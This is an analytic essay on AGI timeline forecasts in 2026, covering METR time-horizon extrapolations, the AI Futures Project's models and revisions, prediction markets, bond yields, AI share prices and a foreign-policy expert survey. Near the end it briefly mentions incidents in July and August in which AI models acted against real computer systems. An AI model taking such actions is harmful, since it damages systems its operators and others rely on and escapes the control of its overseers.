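Surveys of AI researchers don't yet reflect the progress of autumn 2026. More current forecasts come from measured trends, from models built on those trends, and from individuals who revise their dates as news comes in. Most of these forecasts place the important milestones well before the surveys' central dates, and several place them in 2027 or 2028. But the forecasts rely heavily on the same few sources of evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for early dates than it seems.

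### Extrapolating the time horizon

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Length means how long the task takes a human expert. The AI itself usually works several times faster. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to how often the agents succeed. One way to write the curve is

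$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

In May 2026 METR's 80% horizon for the leading model was 3 hours 6 minutes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings still needed was

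$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2000}{3.1}\right) \approx 9.3$$

If the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace, it will reach a working year in mid-2029, or in late 2031 if it doubles every seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025.

METR published a new measurement in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The week is presumably the 50% horizon. For 80% success, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts benchmark scores into METR's units, and the results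 imply about six to nine hours for recent OpenAI and Google models. Taking eight hours gives:

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | 9.3 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 8 hours at 80%, November 2026 | 8.0 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | 5.6 | autumn 2028 | early 2030 |

The new starting point hardly changes the 80% dates, because progress since May has been close to the four-month trend. Naam's higher estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September would bring the dates forward to autumn 2028 and spring 2030.

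Errors in the starting point have a limited effect on the forecast, since a horizon twice as long removes only one doubling. The measurements are poor at this length. In March METR had only about 230 tasks, none of them over 30 hours, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the extrapolated dates by five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

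The choice between a doubling time of four months and one of seven matters more, and recent evidence favours four. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Reaching 40 hours from there by November 2026 takes about four doublings in 15 months, though METR changed the tasks in between. People who relied on the longer average have been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, already more than the long-run trend implied, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

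A fixed doubling time is an assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier progress was therefore less impressive than it looked. But models have long since passed the 30-minute mark, and their progress has not slowed.

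The trend could also speed up. An AI that can do everything a person can has an infinite horizon, because it can complete tasks of any length, and no exponential trend reaches infinity. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from eight hours, the horizon would then reach a working year in October 2028, nine months sooner than on the fixed trend, and become infinite in early 2030. Nobody has enough data to say whether 10%, 0% or some other figure is right.

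### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can usually check the answer. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours; someone who already knew the project would need less time. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

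The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

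Epoch AI got a similar result with tasks from its own work. None of the six models it tested met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own staff's use of AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. This suggests a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of a little under three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam puts the horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and argues that influential forecasts are badly wrong as a result.

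The 80% figures probably exaggerate the problem. If more than one request in five is impossible, even a perfect AI can't succeed 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon is zero. The gap at 50% is a better guide. Starting from three hours instead of 40 adds between three and four doublings. That delays a horizon of one working year by about 15 months if each doubling takes four months, and by just over two years if each takes seven. This delay is modest, but it assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as METR's. Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the slower growth continues, the dates in the table are many years too early for ordinary research work.

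### From computing power to a model of AI research

Before METR's measure, forecasters usually extrapolated computing power. The most influential example is Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it. Cotra based the estimates partly on biology. If a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in its first 30 years. Other comparisons gave far higher totals, up to about 10^41 for all nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra assigned probabilities to these possibilities, projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040. The method's main weakness was that nobody knew where the answer lay in a range of 17 powers of ten.

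The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, still uses compute in its model but ties it to what AI can actually do. Its unit is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The model estimates when effective compute will be high enough for several milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
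- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

At first the project relied on METR's time horizon to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. That left the date very uncertain, because nobody knows which horizon is long enough. Depending on how quickly the horizon's growth speeds up, the first Automated Coder could arrive anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI. They prefer uplift. In its simplest form, the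 method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated a present uplift (u₀) of 2, a doubling time (d) of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift threshold of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the threshold is reached in May 2028.

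The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. With a present uplift of 1.2, the date moves to spring 2029. The date depends about as much on the doubling time. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 3.5 months from Anthropic's surveys, which brings the date forward to November 2027 if the uplift is 2.

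The full model adds the feedback loop between AI and AI research, which slows as chips become scarce and new ideas get harder to find. AI raises effective compute by taking over coding and by getting better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the project calls research taste. In August the modellers added the assumption that a company must train a new model before it can benefit from its software improvements, which made the most extreme accelerations less likely.

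### The project's changing dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later because they also allowed for much slower progress. Readers often mistook the scenario for a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027.

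Their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The table shows the median dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the change in April. METR's horizon had been growing faster than the forecasters assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

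Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed widely about how late an Automated Coder might arrive, which their medians don't show. In August Kokotajlo was 90% sure of one by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Both thought fast progress was the most likely outcome, but Lifland saw a much greater chance of a delay lasting decades.

In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the project changed its forecasts more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland's forecast shifted especially far, since it had previously put even the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, around 2030.

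They calculate from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

- If AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, the date is July or September 2027.
- Continuing the rise in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027.
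- When the forecasters keep only those runs of their full model in which AI has sped up progress 1.7 times by now, the median is February 2027.

These estimates aren't independent confirmations of one answer. Nearly all of them involve Anthropic, and some are its employees' opinions. METR's estimate of the acceleration is also very uncertain.

February 2027 deserves the least weight. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. When an observation is that surprising, the model may well be wrong, and the few runs that match the observation are an unreliable guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues examine several explanations for the error without reaching firm conclusions. They also published in a hurry and acknowledge that the modelling may contain mistakes.

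On the other hand, they are willing to revise their forecasts in both directions, and their central claims have held up better than many critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that to about 75%. Their November forecast is good evidence that automated research could arrive very soon, but weaker evidence that 2027 is more likely than not.

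### Other forecasters

In autumn 2026, several other prominent forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, perhaps one that could work out general relativity from what people knew in 1911. In November, Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" will exist before 2028, Digg reported. Legg uses that term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, so an AI could meet his definition years before it met Hassabis's.

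The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the analysis of explosive growth discussed earlier, expects advanced AI later than the others do. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still within a generation and well before the expert panel's date of around 2057 for AGI.

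The gap between 2028 and 2040 also overstates the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028, and Erdil gives a 20% chance of something similar a year later. Both sides consider it possible but not certain that such AI will arrive within about two years. Full automation also includes physical work, so even someone who expected superhuman AI researchers in 2028 might not expect full automation until the late 2030s, after companies had built enough robots.

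Three assumptions account for most of the real disagreement. One is whether AI labour can make up for scarce chips. If it can, a Superhuman AI Researcher would lead within months to AI that beats experts in every field, but if experiments remain the bottleneck, that step could take years.

Another question is how far success at checkable tasks carries over to other work. Patel was impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, so companies can train models on millions of scored attempts. Choosing a research direction, managing people or planning a war gives slower and less certain feedback. Results from METR's judgement tasks and OpenAI's internal work suggest that success does carry over, but only partly, which supports dates later than 2027 for AI that beats experts at nearly everything.

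The third is how much weight to give the last year. Extrapolating from October 2025 gives dates in 2027 or 2028, while averaging over a decade gives dates in the 2030s. The faster trend has continued for long enough, and on enough measures, that it should count for more than the older average. But it depends on rapidly increasing spending on chips, so it could also end quickly.

Hassabis and Legg know about unreleased systems, but they work for a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near. Patel and Sentinel don't have that conflict of interest, though they read the same METR report and saw the same proofs as everyone else. Because all five forecasters changed their minds in the same two months for much the same reasons, their revised forecasts are closer to one new piece of evidence than to five.

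AI companies' targets differ from forecasts. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. This is less ambitious than a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary. OpenAI may therefore expect somewhat slower progress than Lifland and colleagues do, unless it chose a target it was confident of meeting.

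### If companies or governments slow down

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. But Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies can't yet make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe.

Support for slowing AI development grew quickly in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. Earlier that month, OpenAI had written that it shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

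The detailed proposals are much milder than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes that the US government be able to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If three such models lay between today's AI and a Superhuman AI Researcher, the waits would add at most six to nine months, because other research could continue in the meantime. A milestone due in late 2027 would then arrive by autumn 2028.

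Even this would be hard to pass. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The Democrats won the midterm elections, but Congress would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Companies could slow down voluntarily, but each would have to trust its competitors to do the same. American companies can't count on Chinese ones to wait.

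A slowdown that delays these milestones by a year or more therefore looks unlikely before the end of 2027, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance. A serious accident could quickly raise that chance. The government showed in June that it can act fast, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Even if a slowdown ruled out Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, a 10% chance of one would lower the project's 35–65% range only to about 32–59%. The possibility of a slowdown matters much more for dates in the 2030s, because governments would have years to see what AI was doing and negotiate limits.

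A slowdown that applied only in the United States could affect the balance of power more than it affected the date of AGI. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind Anthropic's. A single wait of 60 to 90 days could eliminate most of that lead if Chinese developers kept working.

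## What market prices imply about the timing

Some people trust market prices more than surveys because traders lose money when they are wrong, while most of the forecasters discussed so far lose little if their dates are wrong. On prediction platforms, people forecast or bet on AGI directly, under written rules. Far more money is invested in bonds and shares, but inferring a date for AI from their prices requires some economic theory.

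### Dates on prediction platforms

The best-known date comes from a platform where people compete for points instead of money. In late 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. The question resolves when developers announce a single system that can:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine
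- control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions
- average 90% on a large multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The best models have probably met the exam and programming conditions already, so the date depends heavily on robots. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition for this dependence. An AI could do most office work and scientific research without meeting the definition, and one that met it might still be poor at long projects. Sarma and colleagues suspect that platforms' dates tend to be too early for AGI in the broader sense, because their questions need narrow, checkable conditions, which are easier to satisfy.

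The forecast has moved back and forth:

| Forecast made in | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Mid-2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| Late 2026 | – | April 2030 | – |

The recent move isn't independent of the forecasts in the previous section, since Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the key factors for this question.

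In 2020 the Metaculus user Anthony posted an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which requires no robot. Its conditions include a school maths exam, an old Atari game and a Turing test modelled on a contest that no longer takes place. The median forecast moved from October 2027 in autumn 2025 to June 2028 by mid-2026. AI improved a great deal in between, so forecasters may have chosen later dates because they had come to doubt that anyone would run these particular tests.

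Kalshi and Polymarket avoid the testing problem by letting people bet real money on what companies will announce. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows Kalshi's prices from around the middle of 2026, which implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. A company must explicitly state that it has achieved AGI, and words such as "near-AGI" don't count. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). That probably doesn't meet the rule, but it shows how much the result depends on how companies market their models.

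The Kalshi prices also make little sense as a technical forecast, because it would be strange for AGI to become less likely as AI improves. If no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, the prices imply a 19% chance of an announcement during that year, but only 7% the year after.

A separate Kalshi market concerns OpenAI alone. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket's price for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 was 12% in June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

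### Why distant questions attract little money

By June, people had traded only about $78,000 on that Polymarket question. The Information reports that bets on which company had the latest and best model, or when one would come out, were far more popular, with nearly $10 million in one week on a single OpenAI model.

The returns explain much of the difference. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives within four years costs 15 cents. A trader who is certain that AGI won't arrive can bet against it for 85 cents and collect $1 at the end, a return of about 4% a year. A government bond pays roughly the same, so even that trader has little reason to push the price below 15 cents. Someone who was 90% sure of an announcement before 2031, and bought Kalshi's contract at 73 cents in mid-2026, could expect under 5% a year, with a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. Kalshi has paid interest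 on open positions, which improves the return but doesn't make such bets very attractive.

People also have less reason to bet on AGI arriving, because their winnings would matter less if it made everyone rich, and they couldn't collect if it killed everyone. Thin markets are cheap to manipulate, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, people with money in AI companies may want the date to look early. A price of 44% is therefore only a rough guide to what informed people believe, even about announcements.

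### Interest rates and expected growth

Bond markets are much larger. The US government alone has about $30 trillion of tradable debt, and its longest bonds run for 30 years. In 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be much higher than they were.

People prefer to spread their spending over time, so someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people expect this, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to find lenders. Rates also rise if people think they may soon die, because their savings would then be no use to them. So the argument applies to both good and bad outcomes from AI.

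The standard formula is

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, and g is the expected growth of spending per person. The term γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. When γ is 1, someone who spends twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and expected growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. With γ of 2 it would rise from 5% to 21%. A yearly risk of extinction adds roughly its own size, so a risk of 1% a year adds one percentage point.

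Those figures assume that everyone is sure about growth. If they aren't, the effect is much smaller. For a bond that pays once, after T years, and with γ of 1, the yield is

$$y = \rho - \frac{1}{T}\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C_0}{C_T}\right]$$

where C₀ is spending today, C_T is spending when the bond pays, and E means the average over possible futures. Suppose growth is 2% for ten years, and then either jumps to 10% for the next 20 or stays at 2%. The 30-year yield depends on the probability of the jump:

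| Probability that growth jumps | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 50% chance of a boom adds 1.7 points, less than a third of what certainty adds. The bond is most valuable to its owner if the boom never comes, so people who are unsure whether it will still want to hold the bond.

In early 2026 the American government paid roughly 2.5% a year above inflation on 30-year bonds, and a little under 2% on ten-year ones. Even if the 30-year yield had risen by a percentage point since then, it would only be at about the level the table shows for a 20% chance of a boom. The ten-year yield is harder to reconcile with the earliest forecasts. By the same calculation, a 50% chance that growth jumps to 10% within two years should raise the ten-year yield from 3% to 5.7%.

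The change in yields is more informative than their level, because the formula predicts the level poorly. In 2021 American 30-year real yields were below zero, although hardly anyone expected spending to shrink for a generation. They have since risen by around three percentage points. Most of that rise came in 2022 and 2023, when central banks were fighting inflation, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to AI.

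Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for low yields. Either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly underestimating it. A third possibility is that AGI arrives soon but growth hardly changes. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to American growth by 2050. If investors agree, AGI in 2030 would raise long-term yields by a point at most. Low bond yields are therefore evidence that investors don't expect a boom, but only indirect evidence against early AGI.

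### Tests of the argument

The formula is central to economic theory, but some earlier research had found little connection between growth and interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore tested it with data from many countries. They calculated real interest rates by subtracting forecasters' expected inflation from long-term bond yields, and found that these rates were higher where people expected faster growth. This supports the direction of the effect, but ordinary growth forecasts differ by a few percentage points at most, so nobody knows whether the relationship would hold if growth jumped to 10% or 30%.

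Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined American bond yields before and after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, with the largest moves in long-term bonds. Ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds all showed this pattern. Long-term yields should have risen if each release had made investors expect transformative AI sooner. Under the theory, the fall means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or extraordinary abundance, as less likely.

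It would be a surprise if bond traders had really concluded from GPT-4 that the economy would grow more slowly.

More likely, the releases disappointed people who had expected more, or other news moved yields. There were few releases, and a window of several weeks also contains central bank decisions and employment figures. The study is good evidence that new models in those years didn't cause investors to rush to price in a boom. It can't show how they reacted to the much larger advances of 2026.

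### Reasons to discount the bond market

Investors may be wrong. American share prices hit a record on 19 February 2020, when the coronavirus had already shut down much of Hubei province in China, and then fell by about a third in five weeks. Many owners of long-term bonds, such as pension funds and insurers, hold them to cover future payments and may give little thought to growth in 2045. Some evidence also suggests that smaller markets can be beaten. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes start-ups that claim their AI forecasters do better than Kalshi's prices and the stock market.

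If yields are too low, someone could profit by betting against long-term bonds. A rise in the 30-year yield from 2.5% to 4.7% would cut the price of a bond that pays only at maturity by almost half. But the bet pays only once other investors change their minds. If that takes eight years, the trader has to cover losses and borrowing costs until then, and clients may withdraw their money long before. The people most convinced that AGI is near also have far too little capital to move a $30 trillion market.

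The formula also treats everyone as one average person, so it ignores how the gains are distributed. AI might make a small group of owners much richer while most workers expect their incomes to fall by 2% a year. With the same impatience and γ, the workers would lend at −1%, while owners who expected 10% growth would be willing to borrow at 11%. The market rate could settle almost anywhere in between, depending on how much each group can lend or borrow. Yields could therefore be low even during a boom if most savers did not expect to benefit from it.

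Competition for a share of AI labour could also push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households whose share of AI labour depends on how wealthy they are when transformative AI arrives. They compete to build up capital beforehand and accept a poor return on it because it also brings a claim on AI labour. One-year interest rates in the model rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Actual rates are not that high, so either few people expect such competition or they aren't acting on it.

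Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the same goods, which makes an extra dollar less valuable, or it can mean new things to buy. If AI led to a treatment that added 30 healthy years to a person's life, many people would save hard to afford it, and interest rates could fall. This seems plausible for medicine, but new products seem less likely to outweigh a tenfold rise in income for most people.

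The uneven gains and the lack of capital seem the most serious of these objections. Low yields are still decent evidence that few large investors expect growth of 10% or more within a decade or so, but they are weak evidence about whether those investors are right.

### The fall in AI shares

AI companies' own investments look like a much more confident forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that the largest project of the 1980s AI boom received roughly $500 million over a decade, less than a hundredth of what the big technology firms now spend in a year. But a company may also spend to keep a competitor from getting there first, even if it thinks AGI is far off.

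Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. A claim on a fixed share of the whole economy's output is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly payment, where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. With the earlier figures, this multiple is 1/(0.03 − 0.02) = 100 at 2% growth and 1/(0.11 − 0.10) = 100 at 10% growth. The multiple is unrealistically high because the formula ignores risk, but the example shows that overall share prices might not change at all when investors expect a boom.

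The price of a single AI company depends mostly on how much of the profit from AI it is likely to keep. In early November, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* considered $1.50–1.75 trillion the most likely range for the company's value when it lists its shares. A company with profits equal to 1% of the world's wages, or about $0.6 trillion a year, would be worth around $12 trillion if investors paid 20 times its profits. A value of $1.6 trillion could mean that investors see a 13% chance of Anthropic reaching such profits, or that they are sure AGI is coming but expect competition to take most of the profit.

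AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, but investors could have changed their minds about several things. Share prices would fall by about a quarter if investors who want a 10% yearly return decided that all the profits would come three years later. They would fall by about as much if investors wanted 12% instead of 10% on profits about 15 years away, or if they thought competition would reduce those profits by a quarter. We can't tell from the price alone which of these happened. Chip shares can even fall because AI is advancing. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model cheaply.

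The fall in prices is therefore very weak evidence that investors expect AGI later. Metaculus's forecast date for AGI shifted earlier by about three years between mid and late 2026. The fall matters more as a possible cause of delay, because companies that can't borrow or sell shares on good terms will have to buy fewer chips.

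## What foreign-policy experts expect of the world order by 2035

Most of the forecasts so far concern AI itself, economic growth or market prices. Two recent surveys asked foreign-policy experts how power will be distributed in about ten years. Respondents generally know states and alliances better than they know AI. They expect international rules and institutions to weaken, but hardly any of those asked expect one country to dominate, even though most of the same people expect AGI by then.

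### How many will be able to build frontier AI

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran its survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026. It emailed its members and a network of foreign-policy institutes in other countries. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Only 237 people answered every section, so the results on policy come from about two thirds of the sample.

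Of the about 230 people who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. International relations and security was the most common field (28%), while 17% worked in AI or computer science research. On a five-point scale, 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five, but 39% rated their knowledge of AI that highly.

The main question was how widely the ability to build frontier AI will have spread by 2035. Respondents answered on a slider from "two or three actors" to "dozens". By the Council's count, 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, and only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five points, so the result is closer to a tie than to a clear majority for diffusion.

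The answers are also vaguer than the summary suggests. Only the ends of the slider had labels, but the Council treats everyone on one side of the midpoint as expecting two or three actors and everyone on the other side as expecting dozens. Someone who expected eight could have landed in either group. Some people may also have counted countries while others counted companies. If the United States and China stay ahead, that makes two countries but at least half a dozen companies.

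The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests that the two camps disagree about the technology. One expects better models to keep requiring more computing power, which few can afford. The other expects new algorithms or chips to make frontier AI cheap. But the richest developers can use cheaper methods too, and respondents were told to consider the frontier as it will be in 2035. Dozens of countries may well be able to match today's best models by then, but dozens of developers seem much less likely to match the best models of 2035 unless progress slows a lot.

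Opinions differed sharply by age:

| Age | Respondents | Expected concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and older | 95 | 32% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance. Without the oldest group, about 57% of respondents expected concentration, so the small majority for diffusion depends on how many older people replied. One guess is that younger respondents follow AI more closely. Another is that older ones are thinking of the personal computer and the internet, which spread widely.

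### Rules, companies and the gains from AI

The experts agreed much more about governance. More than 80% expected common rules for AI to be weak in 2035. The median score was 29 out of 100, where 100 means that all major countries follow the same enforced rules. The most common guess was that a binding agreement, if one emerged, would come from a deal between the United States and China.

Respondents also rated how possible events in the next three years would change their estimates. More than 60% thought that frontier AI would become more concentrated if a government took over a leading AI company, or after a serious accident. More than 65% thought it would spread if someone released an open model as good as the best closed ones. Over 70% thought an accident would lead to more coherent governance. In its summary, the Council says that over 70% consider an accident "the most likely trigger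 for change", but respondents rated each event separately and were not asked which was most likely.

The incidents of July and August, in which AI models acted against real computer systems, were a small test of this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list only American official responses, such as a request from members of Congress for a briefing and instructions from state attorneys general to preserve records. A far more harmful accident might still push governments to act together.

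Three-quarters of respondents expected AI to give non-state actors more leverage over states, and nearly 70% thought AI companies would gain the most. But the other options were criminals, armed groups and campaigners, so a respondent could choose AI companies and still expect governments to stay in charge. Neither answer implies that a company could refuse its own government on a matter of national security. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models four days before the survey closed, so most respondents had probably already replied.

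The Council on Foreign Relations' survey *AI and the Next Global Order* has two published figures for the share of respondents who expect a small group to get most of the productivity gains from AI. The summary gives 68%, while the full results give a little more than 50%. The figures probably differ because the questionnaire offered "advanced economies" and "a small number of private actors, regardless of geography" as separate answers. The 68% combines the two, and the lower figure seems to cover only advanced economies. If so, about half of respondents expected rich countries to gain the most, and only about one in six expected a few private actors to. Respondents were therefore mainly predicting inequality between countries, which gives little support to the idea that wealth will move from states to companies.

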